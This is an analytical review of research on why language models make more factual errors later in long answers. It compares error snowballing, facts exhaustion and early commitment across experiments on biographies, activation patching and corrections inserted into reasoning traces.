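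The difference in precision between the two versions is not good evidence that planted errors improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error, but we can estimate one. With 183 people and about 60 claims each, each version has roughly 11,000 later claims. Even if every claim were independent, the difference between the two precision figures would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and the observed difference was 0.38. The second sentence alone has far fewer claims, so the standard error there is well over a point, and the half-point drop is very weak evidence of an effect.

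### More text, or more on the same topic?

In the long-context test, the amount of earlier text made almost no difference to the precision of what followed. GPT-4o wrote biographies in two sections, first 100 to 500 words on the person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on their career. Only the career section was scored. As the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the career section's precision went from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first section covered personal life instead, it went from 92.49% to 92.79%.

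This result is also arguably better evidence about error propagation than the planted errors, because the model made these mistakes itself. At the rate Min and colleagues found for ChatGPT, 400 words contain around 90 claims. Zhao and colleagues' 400-word texts on early and personal life were 82.49% precise, which would mean about 15 false claims. That is perhaps a dozen more than in a 100-word text, yet the career section was almost as accurate after the longer text as after the shorter one.

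*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), which studies models that describe images, also finds more errors later in a response, but proposes that the context is a deeper cause than length itself. This differs from the result on career sections, but the two need not conflict, because an image description keeps returning to the same scene while a career section moves on to new material.

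To test facts exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split equally between two. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was higher with two topics for every pair they tried. The gain was smallest for early life and career (86.02% to 88.27%) and largest for early life and personal life (82.49% to 85.35%).

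The last pair gives a rough idea of how quickly the model runs out of facts. If the 400-word text is like the 200-word text with another 200 words added, about 15% of claims are false in the first half and about 20% in the second. So accuracy seems to keep falling on a single narrow topic. A general biography can move to a new topic before this happens, which may be why its error rate levels off after the opening.

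GPT-4o made such guesses in its biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. In the versions of up to 300 words, he joined the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir in 1997. In the 400-word version he joined on March 7, 1994, and in the 500-word version on July 7, 2000. The two longer texts give more exact dates that contradict each other, and nothing earlier in either text requires the date it gives.

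Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the primary cause of the decline. The two-topic experiment supports this, but snowballing could produce the same result. A false claim about someone's school is more likely to affect the next 200 words if those words are also about childhood than if they are about a career. Changing the topic might therefore help by reducing the influence of earlier errors.

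Some of the apparent exhaustion may also be a measurement error, because obscure details are both harder for the model to know and harder for the checker to confirm. A true detail about someone's childhood could easily be missing from both the Wikipedia page and the search results that Zhao and colleagues used, and 400 words on childhood will contain more such details than 200 words.

### Asking the same questions separately

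Asking for each fact on its own tests more directly whether missing knowledge causes later errors. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, did this with 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote five questions on each of 600 topics. Each model answered all five in one response and then each one separately.

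In the combined responses, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct answers, the next was correct 57% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers, accuracy was 24% instead of 45%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take this as confirmation of snowballing. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of wrong answers may just mean that the topic is obscure.

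Comparing the combined response with answers to the same questions asked separately is more informative. For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time, and both wrong was more common. If a model's answers match in this way 75% of the time, at least 37.5% must be wrong both times, and at most 25% can be wrong only in the combined response. So at least 60% of the errors in the combined response are on questions that the model also gets wrong when asked separately, and we don't need an earlier false claim to explain them.

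That leaves up to 40% that need another explanation, and snowballing is only one candidate. A model with five questions to cover may skip some, and the scoring counted a skipped question as a wrong answer. The fall in accuracy from the first question to the fifth is also hard to interpret, because Obaid ul Islam and colleagues do not report accuracy by position for the separate questions. The model that wrote the questions may have put the easier ones first.

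### Does the decline appear everywhere?

Chakrabarti argues against facts exhaustion. If missing knowledge causes the decline in accuracy, the decline should be worst for subjects on which little has been written. Chakrabarti took 48 subjects from real chatbot conversations, half with a Wikipedia page and half without, and measured the decline in 11 models. The decline was statistically significant in ten models for subjects with a page but in only six for subjects without one. Chakrabarti concludes that the availability of knowledge affects how accurate an answer is at the start but does not remove the decline.

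This counts against the idea that only obscure subjects cause trouble. It is weaker evidence against facts exhaustion, because a model needs some reliable facts before it can run out of them. If most of its claims about an obscure subject are false from the start, its accuracy can't fall much. With a well-documented subject, the model can start accurately and still run out of facts later. The sample was also small, with only 24 subjects in each half.

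Other studies find no decline. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) looked at answers about subjects from the same collection and found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end. But its results by position cover only answers of up to 12 claims, which may be too short for the model to run out of facts.

Longer answers need not be less accurate either. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, sorted the responses of Moonshot's Kimi K3 into four groups by number of claims. The proportion of responses containing at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the shortest group to 81% in the longest, but the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. Length alone can produce this pattern. If every claim has an independent 4% chance of being unconfirmed, a response with 14 claims has a 43% chance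 of containing at least one, and a response with 41 claims has an 81% chance. If errors generally caused more errors, we would expect the share of unconfirmed claims to be higher in longer responses. Facts exhaustion would also raise the share, unless the agent can look up more facts as it needs them, which seems likely in this kind of work.

### What a weak link means for repair

The previous section estimated that repairing one false claim in Qwen3-8B's mixed answers would prevent about 0.27 later ones. The same reasoning gives a general formula, which we can apply to GPT-4o's weaker correlation. Let $a$ be the chance that a claim is false after a true one, $b$ the chance that it is false after a false one, and $d = b - a$ the difference. If the current claim is false with probability $p_t$, the chance that the next one is false is

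$$p_{t+1} = a + d\,p_t$$

Repair lowers $p_t$ from 1 to 0, so the next claim's chance of being false falls by $d$, the chance for the one after that falls by $d^2$, and so on. With enough claims remaining, the total number of later false claims prevented is

$$d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

In a chain like this, the autocorrelation is $d$ between neighbouring claims and $d^2$ between claims two apart. GPT-4o's figure of 0.1 for neighbouring claims therefore implies only 0.01 for claims two apart, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found. With $d = 0.1$, repairing one claim would prevent about 0.11 later false claims, so it would take about nine repairs to prevent one. In a biography with 5.6 later false claims, one repair would reduce that number by about 2%.

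The same calculation works with the pairs of rates that Chakrabarti reports.

| Data | False after a true claim ($a$) | False after a false claim ($b$) | $d$ | Later false claims prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o biographies (Zhao and colleagues) | – | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B biographies (Zhao and colleagues) | – | – | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mixed answers (Chakrabarti) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
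| Qwen3-8B, mixed answers (Chakrabarti) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, all answers (Chakrabarti) | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The figure in the last row is almost certainly too high, because it includes the difference between easy and hard topics, which the mixed answers partly remove. Even 0.72 would mean that correcting a false claim prevents fewer than one other false claim on average.

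All these estimates assume that the whole association is causal. If some of it comes from hard passages, or from one mistake split into two claims, repair will prevent fewer errors than estimated. The estimates also assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout the text, that repair does not change how many claims follow, and that a corrected claim affects the model in the same way as a true claim it wrote itself.

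The assumption most likely to make the estimates too low is that a claim directly affects only the next one. If a false claim instead raised the risk of error in every later claim by one percentage point, the autocorrelation would be only about 0.01 at each distance, too small to notice. But over 60 claims, the effect would add up to 0.6 extra false claims, more than five times the 0.11 above. Near-zero correlations at longer distances therefore don't rule out a lasting influence large enough to matter.

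The other experiments make a general influence of this kind unlikely. If each false claim raised the risk of later errors by one point, a planted error should have lowered later precision by about a point, but precision rose slightly. In the long-context test, a dozen extra false claims should have lowered the precision of the career section by about 12 points, or by more than one point if the influence were a tenth as strong, but it fell by only 0.24 points.

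### What the planted errors leave out

A false claim could still have a strong effect on the few later claims that build on it, and the planted-error test was poorly suited to finding this. The instructions limited the errors to small changes, such as to places, dates or minor career details, and excluded any that altered the main point of the sentence. Hardly anything else in a biography of Harrison Ford depends on whether he was born on July 13, 1942 or July 14, 1943. GPT-4's answer that 9677 is not prime was different, because the model then had to invent factors to justify it. Zhao and colleagues' test provides little evidence about justifications of that kind.

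It also planted its errors in first sentences that were 97% accurate before the change, so GPT-4o could usually return to the correct fact, as it did with Cleveland. When a model makes its own mistake in the first sentence, it may have no correct fact to return to. The false sentence also came from the user's instruction, and a model may treat that differently from its own writing. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that an unmodified Qwen3-8B internally represents a false fact in its prompt as false.

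The test was also too small to detect the weak link that the autocorrelation suggests. The drop in first-sentence precision amounts to about 0.6 extra false claims if the sentence contained four claims, or one if it contained seven. If each led to 0.11 later errors, we would expect about 0.1 more false claims per biography, or less than 0.2 percentage points, which is under half the standard error estimated above. Even with Chakrabarti's figure of 0.27, the effect would be hard to detect. The experiment shows that a small error in a familiar fact does not make the rest of a biography much less accurate, but it can't show whether such an error has a weak effect or none.

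A better test would plant errors that could affect later claims, such as the wrong profession or country, in biographies of people the model has little information about. It would also keep separate counts of the claims that build on the planted error and those that don't.

### How far the two views agree

The average link between errors can be weak even if a false claim strongly affects a small share of the claims that follow it. Suppose that 11% of the claims that follow a false one build on it and are always false. The other 89% are false at the usual rate, which is about 9% in GPT-4o's biographies. The chance of a false claim after a false one is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.09, or about 0.19, which is 0.10 higher than usual. Snowballing could therefore be almost certain when a claim depends on a false one, and the overall correlation could still be as small as the one Zhao and colleagues measured.

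Min and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how common such claims are. Their annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant to the person without checking whether it was true. For instance, if a biography wrongly credits an actor with a film, a sentence about the film's director is irrelevant to that actor. Min and colleagues found that irrelevant claims from InstructGPT and ChatGPT nearly always depended on an earlier unsupported claim. Both systems made about three irrelevant claims for every ten unsupported ones.

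That figure is close to the 0.27 from Chakrabarti's mixed answers, although the two measure different things. A claim about the film's director may be true, and the annotators would have marked many other dependent claims as simply unsupported. These systems also made far more errors than GPT-4o, so later claims had more errors to depend on. Still, the figure suggests that dependent claims are a fairly small part of the errors in a biography.

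The two views therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they apply to different kinds of text. In the yes-or-no questions, the explanation exists to support the answer, so nearly everything depends on the first claim, and correcting it could prevent most of the later errors. In a biography, most claims are independent of each other. Changing topic halfway through 400 words would prevent about two false claims out of 90, on Zhao and colleagues' figures, while correcting a single false claim would prevent about a tenth of a false claim.

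## The view that the model is committed before a correction can take hold

On the commitment view, later errors do come from the first one, but correcting it may not help, because the course of the answer is set before anyone can correct the first false claim or because the model continues as if the correction weren't there. Two studies address this most directly because they vary when the intervention happens. Akarlar copied internal states between true and false answers to the same prompt. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, inserted true statements into reasoning traces that had gone wrong.

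"Committed" can mean that the false claim itself keeps the model in error, or that something else does. If an editor deletes the claim and everything after it, the claim can no longer affect the model, which continues only from its prefix. If the model then makes the same mistake, the cause must be the question, the earlier text or gaps in its knowledge. But if the false claim stays and the correction comes after it, the model conditions on both, so the claim can still affect the answer.

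### One prompt, twenty answers

Akarlar tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters, on 61 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences. Some required a fact ("The capital of Myanmar is a city called"). Some contained a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,"), and others mentioned things that don't exist, such as the Edict of Valstrom. The model completed each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. A program classed each completion as correct, false or neither by searching it for listed words.

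For 27 of the 61 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. Because each prompt was the same for all its completions, the difference between the true and false ones must come from the tokens the software randomly sampled.

Akarlar then compared the model's next-token probabilities in the true and false runs. They were the same before the first token, because the model had read the same prompt in both. After the first token, they diverged sharply in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. For Myanmar, the model wrote either Naypyidaw, which is correct, or Yangon, and then described the city it had named. Akarlar concludes that the model commits itself at the first generated token.

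The sudden divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because two texts with different first words will lead to different predictions for the second word whether or not either contains an error. In the Myanmar example, the first word is also the false claim, so the model became committed when it made the claim, not earlier. This is ordinary snowballing, and a correction could still replace the word.

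Sampling new continuations from each token, as Bigelow and colleagues did, would be a better test of commitment. In their example, the likely answer changed well into the text. Even some of Akarlar's prompts seem to split after the first word. For example, the true and false completions given for the Amazon prompt both begin with "it".

### Copying activations between runs

The next experiment tried to turn a false run into a true one. Qwen2.5-1.5B passes each token through 28 layers, and after each layer the token has a new list of 1,536 numbers, called its activation. Later layers and later tokens draw on these numbers. Activation patching overwrites the activation at one layer and one step with the activation from another run, and the model then continues from there. For layer $l$ and step $t$:

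$$\mathbf{h}_{l}^{(t),\,\text{target}} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_{l}^{(t),\,\text{source}}$$

In a correction, the target is a false run and the source is a true run of the same prompt, while a corruption reverses these roles. Akarlar tried 8 of the 27 prompts three times each, giving 24 trials for every combination of layer and step.

The main results come from step 1, just after the first token. Correction worked best at layer 24, where 33.3% of false runs became correct. Corruption worked best at layer 20, where 87.5% of true runs became false. Three controls suggest how often a false run would become correct anyway:

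| What went into the false run | Share that became correct |
|---|---|
| Activation from a true run of the same prompt (best layer) | 33.3% |
| Activation from a correct answer to a different prompt | 12.5% |
| Activation from another false run of the same prompt | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 10.4% |

Akarlar compares hallucination to a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave.

### How much the patches really did

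The experiment has no equivalent controls for corruption, so there is no baseline for the 87.5%. Another part of the paper supplies a rough substitute. Akarlar varied the step of the patch from 0 to 4 at layer 20, and reports that corruption succeeded in 58% to 67% of trials at every step. At step 0 the model has read only the prompt, so the true and false runs have identical activations, as Akarlar's measurements confirm, and copying one into the other changes nothing. A patch with no effect was therefore followed by a false answer at least 58% of the time.

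That is about what we should expect from simply drawing again. In the original 20 draws, 55% of the completions of the 27 prompts were false and 32% were correct. This imbalance could explain much of the gap between corruption and correction even if there is no basin.

The 10.4% baseline is also puzzling. Akarlar describes it as sampling the prompt again without a patch, which should give a correct answer about 32% of the time. Even the eight prompts with the fewest correct completions averaged 16%. The figure would make more sense if the baseline runs kept the first token of the false answer, but the paper doesn't describe them that way. If the right baseline is 32%, the best correction result doesn't improve on it.

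Choosing the best of 28 layers also inflates both headline figures. Averaged over all layers, correction succeeded in 16.0% of trials and corruption in 68.5%. With 24 trials per layer, chance alone would make correction rates vary between layers with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, and the observed value was 6.5. If every layer had the same true correction rate of 16%, the best one would still reach 33.3% slightly more than half the time. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends repeating them with at least 100 trials per condition.

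The paper even gives four different results for what appears to be the same condition, a single correction at layer 20 and step 1:

| Where the figure appears | Success rate | Trials out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | 8 |
| Comparison of steps | 29.2% | 7 |
| Full list of layers | 20.8% | 5 |
| Comparison of one step with several | 12.5% | 3 |

The first may be the layer 24 result with the wrong label. The others could be separate runs with different random draws, which would show how unstable a figure based on 24 trials is.

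This matters most for the claim about timing. Correction fell from 29.2% at step 1 to 12.5% by step 3, which Akarlar interprets as a sign of a narrow window for intervention. The difference is four trials, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. A patch at step 1 also had a correction rate of 12.5% in the comparison between patching one step and patching several.

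In that last comparison, patching four steps in a row raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar infers that escaping a false answer takes sustained pressure. The two figures differ by five trials, so this inference is also tentative. It would not be surprising if true, though, because overwriting the model's state for four consecutive tokens comes close to determining them.

### Was the answer settled by the prompt?

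Akarlar also looked for commitment before the first token. A simple statistical model used the activations at the end of each prompt to predict what share of the 20 completions would be false. The predicted and actual shares correlated strongly (0.776), and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a correlation as high.

Most of this comes from recognising the type of prompt. The model gave false completions 89% of the time for invented things and 23% for ordinary facts, so telling the two apart is enough for a good prediction. Within each type, the correlation was −0.05 for invented things, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for the 14 factual prompts. None of these differs reliably from zero.

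So the prompt does determine much of the outcome, but missing knowledge could explain this as well as commitment could. A model can't accurately describe the provisions of the Edict of Valstrom, because there was no such edict. It will probably invent some however early it is corrected, unless the correction is that the edict never existed.

### Does editing activations tell us about editing text?

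A patch changes the model's activations but not the text it has already written. In the Myanmar example, a correction at step 1 overwrites one layer's activation for "Yangon" with the one for "Naypyidaw" (treating each name as a single token), but the answer still begins with "Yangon". The layers below the patch still represent the wrong city, and the model can use them when generating every later token. The program that scores the answer may also find the wrong city's name in it, and Akarlar doesn't say how the program treats an answer that names both cities.

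Replacing the word itself has a much more thorough effect, because the model then computes every layer from the new word for the rest of the answer. In Akarlar's sampling experiment, the true and false runs were in exactly the same state until the software drew different tokens. If someone replaces "Yangon" with "Naypyidaw" and deletes everything after it, the model is in the same position as if it had written "Naypyidaw" itself, and it will continue in the same way. On these prompts, an edit to the text should therefore work far more often than 33.3% of the time.

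The patching results are more relevant to corrections that leave the false claim in the text. In preliminary tests, Akarlar found an activation pattern associated with false answers and removed it as the model generated text, but the pattern returned within two or three steps. This is to be expected if the false words were still in the text, because the model would keep processing them. Someone who adds a correction after a false claim, or changes the model's internal state without changing the text, may face the same problem.

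### Inserting a true statement into a reasoning trace

Lu and colleagues edited text in an experiment that used questions about RFCs (Requests for Comments), the technical documents that define how the internet works, because the correct answers are easy to look up. Some questions asked for a fact, such as which older document RFC 3866 replaced. Others asked for the reason behind something untrue and contained three false facts. The researchers kept questions that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got wrong in at least four of five attempts.

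From these, the researchers took 40 reasoning traces with errors. OpenAI's o3 model found the first false statement in each trace, and people checked its choice. The model then wrote a true statement in the style of the trace, with phrases such as "Hmm...". The researchers inserted this statement either before, at, or after the first false claim and cut off the rest of the trace. They then had a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continue from there and give an answer. Two experts judged each result.

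The insertion point determined whether the false claim stayed in the model's context. When the correction came before the claim, the cut removed the claim. A correction at the claim replaced it with the true statement, which is repair in the sense used so far. A correction after the claim left it in the context, followed by a statement that contradicted it.

Across all three points, the model accepted 71.83% of the corrections, meaning that it took them into its reasoning. But only 22.5% of cases ended with a correct answer. Lu and colleagues call this "chain disloyalty". A summary of *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* on the website Paper Notes lists the results for each point:

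| Correction inserted | False claim in view | Correction accepted | Answer changed | Answer still contained an error | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false claim | No | 83.5% | 98.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| At the false claim | No | 65% | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| After the false claim | Yes | 65% | 90% | 85% | 15% |

The last column is 100% minus the one before it, and its average matches the 22.5% in the paper. Two of the other figures don't correspond to a whole number of traces out of 40, so they may be averages over the two kinds of question.

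Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier edits have more influence on the later reasoning. The model did accept earlier corrections more often and change its answer more often after them, but correct answers were most common when the correction replaced the false claim. The final answer was correct in 9 of 40 traces when the correction came before the claim, 12 when it replaced the claim and 6 when it came after. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

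### Why most of the answers stayed wrong

If the model had been committed to its original answer, it should have returned to that answer despite the correction. Instead, the answer changed in at least 90% of cases at every insertion point, usually from one wrong answer to another. For the longer explanations, a change may mean only that some details differed. Still, this looks more like a model that lacks the right answer than one committed to a wrong answer.

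The question about RFC 3866 shows how this can happen. DeepSeek-R1 gave the document a false title about email headers and eventually answered that it had not replaced any earlier document. The real title concerns language tags in LDAP, a system for looking up directory entries. If a correction supplied that title, the model would still have to produce the number of the document that RFC 3866 replaced, which the title doesn't contain.

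The obstacle is different in questions with false facts built in. One asked why certain network nodes must check a UDP checksum (a test for damaged data) to prevent the forging of an HMAC (a code that proves who sent a message). Checking the checksum has nothing to do with preventing forgery. Adding a correction to the reasoning leaves the question unchanged, so the model is still being asked for a reason. Yet Lu and colleagues found that corrections worked better on these questions than on the plain factual ones. That fits the missing-knowledge explanation, since telling the model that a premise is false gives it much of what it needs for a good answer.

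The scoring was also strict. A single remaining error made an answer count as wrong, so a correction that removed four errors out of five would have counted as a failure. The corrections could therefore have prevented many later false claims even in the 77.5% of cases that did not end correctly, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether they did.

The researchers also didn't resample answers without adding corrections. The selection rule allowed DeepSeek-R1 to be right in one attempt out of five, so resampling might have produced correct answers up to about 20% of the time, though probably less often. The 14-billion-parameter model may also know less about these documents than the larger model that wrote the original traces. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether 22.5% reflects a small benefit from the corrections or almost none.

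The reverse experiment is more useful for interpreting the results. The researchers planted a false statement early in each of 30 traces that had led to correct answers, then had the model continue. The model accepted the false statement in 53.3% of cases, but only 20% of the final answers contained an error.

Corruption and correction succeeded about equally rarely here, at 20% and 22.5%, whereas on Akarlar's account corruption should be far easier. The correct traces came from questions that DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly in all five attempts, and the false ones from questions it had nearly always got wrong. In both directions, the model usually gave the answer that its knowledge would have led it to without the edit. GPT-4o did much the same in Zhao and colleagues' test when it went back to linking Mike Trivisonno with Cleveland.

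### What the two studies can say about timing

Neither study corrects similar errors early in some answers and late in others. Akarlar moved the patch by a few tokens within very short completions, and the results changed no more than chance would produce. Lu and colleagues placed the correction before, at or after a single false claim. The "before" and "at" conditions are almost the same test, since both replace the claim with a true statement. The "after" condition changes two things at once, because the correction comes later and the false claim stays in the text.

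If the lower success rate after the claim (15%, against 22.5% and 30%) is real, it is more likely because the false claim was still in the text than because the correction came late. Delay need not matter in itself. An editor who notices an error five sentences late can go back, replace it and delete what followed, which puts the model where it would have been had the editor caught the error at once. This loses the five sentences, some of which may have been true.

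### Other experiments that vary the moment

Among several 2026 studies of longer stretches of reasoning, *Search for Truth from Reasoning* reports the largest effect of timing. It divides reasoning traces into five stages, and the model's recovery rate from errors was 62.9% in the first stage and 24.9% in the last. The paper concludes that intervention must come early because logical errors become entrenched.

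The decline could also occur because a model has more chances to correct a mistake when it still has four-fifths of its reasoning to write than when it is about to answer. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to let the model write as much after a late error as after an early one.

Results from *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) suggest that whether a correction works depends partly on how much room the model has left to reason. The paper's interventions came just before the model gave its final answer to a school mathematics problem. One type corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that a detector had flagged, or 29%. Another inserted words that encouraged the model to keep checking, which extended its reasoning before it answered. Late intervention can therefore work, at least in mathematics, where the problem contains everything the model needs. However, the interventions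 lowered accuracy when the researchers applied them to every problem, and helped only when limited to the 12.3% that the detector picked out, so intervening without first checking for an error can do harm.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that intervening earlier works better, in its case when adjusting the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to make it reason before it answers. The paper suggests that the model may have effectively committed to an answer by the time a late adjustment is made. But some of the unadjusted answers were only about three tokens long, so a late adjustment would come after the model had finished answering. Those cases tell us little about correcting the second sentence of a biography.

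The pattern differs when researchers disturb reasoning that was going well. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) inserted unrelated text or wrong reasoning between 10% and 90% of the way through a trace. In one set of results with unrelated text, accuracy was 75.3% when the text was inserted at the 10% mark and 82.7% at 90%. In one set with wrong reasoning, accuracy rose from 89.3% at the 10% mark to 92.2% at 70%. Early disturbances did slightly more damage even though the model had more time to recover, probably because most of the correct working is already in the text when a late one arrives.

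These results don't fit the view that a model is committed from its first few words. If that were so, a disturbance near the end would make no difference, and wrong reasoning near the start would nearly always ruin the answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that reasoning models often answer correctly after a planted error. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes that hallucination in long reasoning is a state that the model keeps updating, and that the model can revise its beliefs before settling on an answer.

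All of this later evidence comes from reasoning traces, in which models go back over their own work. A model seldom reconsiders a sentence when writing a biography or an encyclopedia-style answer, so a false claim left in the text may have a longer effect there than in a trace. The most useful experiment for that kind of writing would take false claims from different points in an answer, replace some and only contradict others in the next sentence, and have the model write the same number of further claims each time. If replacement worked equally well at every point and contradiction did not, the remaining false text would be the cause of the further errors, rather than any commitment by the model.

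## What happens when the first false claim is replaced

Sadi and colleagues ran the most direct test of repair on factual prose. They took answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it, replaced the wrong fact with the right one, and had the model continue. Far fewer of the new continuations contained errors. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced errors at least as much, so it is doubtful that the improvement depended much on the replacement being true.

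### How the experiment worked

Sadi and colleagues gave 200 questions from SimpleQA to three models, with about 120 billion, 27 billion and 7 billion parameters, all at temperature 0. SimpleQA is a public set of short questions, each with one checkable answer, designed to draw confident mistakes from strong models. The 27-billion-parameter model writes a reasoning trace before answering, and the researchers scored only its final answer.

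Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a fact that the reference answer contradicted and then made at least one more claim that depended on it. The researchers dropped 17 of these because the model had really hedged or refused. For each of the remaining 111, they located the first false claim by hand and compared four conditions:

- **Original:** the answer as the model wrote it.
- **Correct replacement:** the researchers cut the answer just before the false claim, inserted the reference answer, and had the model continue from there.
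- **Wrong replacement:** they made the same cut but inserted a different false fact of the same type, such as another person or another date. A program checked that it matched neither the reference answer nor the model's original error.
- **Asked alone:** they put the same fact to the model as a short question in a fresh session.

Two annotators, who couldn't see the condition labels, independently counted the false claims after the first one. Their agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The blinding can't have been complete, because anyone who knows the reference answer can see which continuation starts from it.

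The researchers registered three hypotheses before collecting data, and later declared six departures from their plan. They expected that a correct replacement would lower the share of answers with a later error by at least 20 percentage points, that where it did help, the model would know the fact when asked about it separately, and that a correct replacement would work better than a wrong one. Only the first prediction held.

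### One item under all four conditions

This invented example uses the chemist from the first section. Suppose the question is where Elin Sørbakk studied, and the reference answer is Bergen.

| Condition | First claim | What the model writes next | Later false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | She studied in Berlin. | She spent three years there in Otto Reinholt's laboratory. | 1 |
| Correct replacement | She studied in Bergen. | Her teacher there was the dye chemist Nils Aaberg. | 1 (he never existed) |
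| Wrong replacement | She studied in Vienna. | She married in 1902 and had two children. | 0 |
| Asked alone | Berlin | – | – |

This item would count in favour of the wrong replacement, "Vienna", over the correct one, "Bergen". The model has no information about where Sørbakk studied, so after "Bergen" it has no true details to add and outputs a made-up teacher. After "Vienna" it happens to move on to her family, which it does have information about.

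### The results

Sadi and colleagues' paper exists in versions with slightly different figures. Both sets appear below, and they lead to the same conclusions.

| Measure | Main figures | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with a later error | 92.5% | 93.3% |
| Same answers after a correct replacement | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Error-free after a correct replacement | 54.6% | 53.3% |
| Error-free after a wrong replacement | 60.8% | 64.4% |
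| p-value for correct against wrong | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Right when asked alone | 2 of 111 | 1 of the 45 answers that a correct replacement had cleared of errors |

The correct replacement also lowered the average number of later false claims from 1.70 to 0.75 per answer. Most of this drop came from answers that no longer had any later false claims. Among answers that still had some, the average fell only from about 1.8 to 1.6.

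The second version has scores for 90 answers in both conditions, so they can be compared one by one. The correct replacement removed every later error from 45 answers and left errors in 39. Three had no later error in either condition, and three had one only after the replacement. Even if all 21 unscored answers had contained an error after the replacement, the share with errors would have been only 57%, so missing data can't explain the fall. Shorter text can't explain it either, because the length of the continuations barely changed.

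The comparison between correct and wrong replacements is less precise. The published percentages are consistent with 97 answers scored in both conditions, which would put the margin of error at about 14 points. The true difference could range from a 20-point advantage for the wrong replacement to an 8-point advantage for the correct one. A p-value of 0.38 doesn't show that the two work equally well, but it would be surprising if the experiment had missed a large advantage for the correct replacement.

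### Was it the repair or the fresh start?

As the first section explained, choosing answers for their later errors makes any new continuation look better, an effect called regression to the mean. To see how large it can be, suppose each answer has its own probability $q$ of containing a later error. If researchers keep only the answers in which an error appeared, the average probability among those they keep is

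$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q]}$$

If half of all answers have a 20% chance of a later error and half have an 80% chance, 68% of fresh continuations of the selected answers would have an error, even with nothing corrected. All the selected answers had a later error by definition, so the share would fall from 100% to 68% just from generating the text again. If every answer had the same 50% chance, the share would fall to 50%, about as low as it was after the correct replacement. The drop is smaller when the risk varies more between answers.

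At temperature 0, the luck comes from the wording of the prefix rather than from random sampling. A small edit can move greedy decoding onto a different path, and the selected answers are those whose original path happened to include an error. Any new fact, true or false, gives the model another path.

We can use the screening figures to estimate roughly how large the effect could be. The 7-billion-parameter model supplied 72 of the 111 answers. If it got 180 of its 200 questions wrong, which seems plausible for a small model on hard questions, then 40% of its wrong answers were followed by a dependent error. After a wrong replacement, 39% of continuations contained an error. We would expect similar rates if a wrong replacement had the same effect as any ordinary wrong answer. But the 180 is a guess, the 39% covers all three models, and some of the unselected answers may have been very short,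 so the match could be a coincidence.

Sampling new continuations with "Berlin" left in place would show whether replacing it reduced later errors. If about half of these continuations still contained an error, the correct replacement would have added nothing beyond the effect of resampling. If 80% did, removing "Berlin" would have helped, even though replacing it with "Vienna" helped as much as the correct replacement did.

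That second outcome would support an explanation that Sadi and colleagues leave open, that any sufficiently different continuation interrupts the chain of errors. The sentence about Reinholt's laboratory depends on Berlin, so a model given "Vienna" may have no Viennese professor to name and may write about something else. The early false claim would still cause the later ones, but a correction would work because it removes that claim, not because it is true. Deleting the claim and starting a new sentence might then work just as well.

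### True statements about the wrong person

The scoring may also have favoured the wrong replacement. Annotators counted a later claim as a failure only if it was false and they could check it against a reference, so they may not have counted a true statement about the wrong person.

If the wrong replacement for the developer of Japan's first arc lamp is Thomas Edison, the model might continue by saying that Edison was born in Ohio in 1847. This is true of Edison, so it would pass the check, and the score would show no later errors. The answer would still have snowballed, because a reader who wanted to know about the lamp's developer would now have a false birthplace and birth date as well as a false name.

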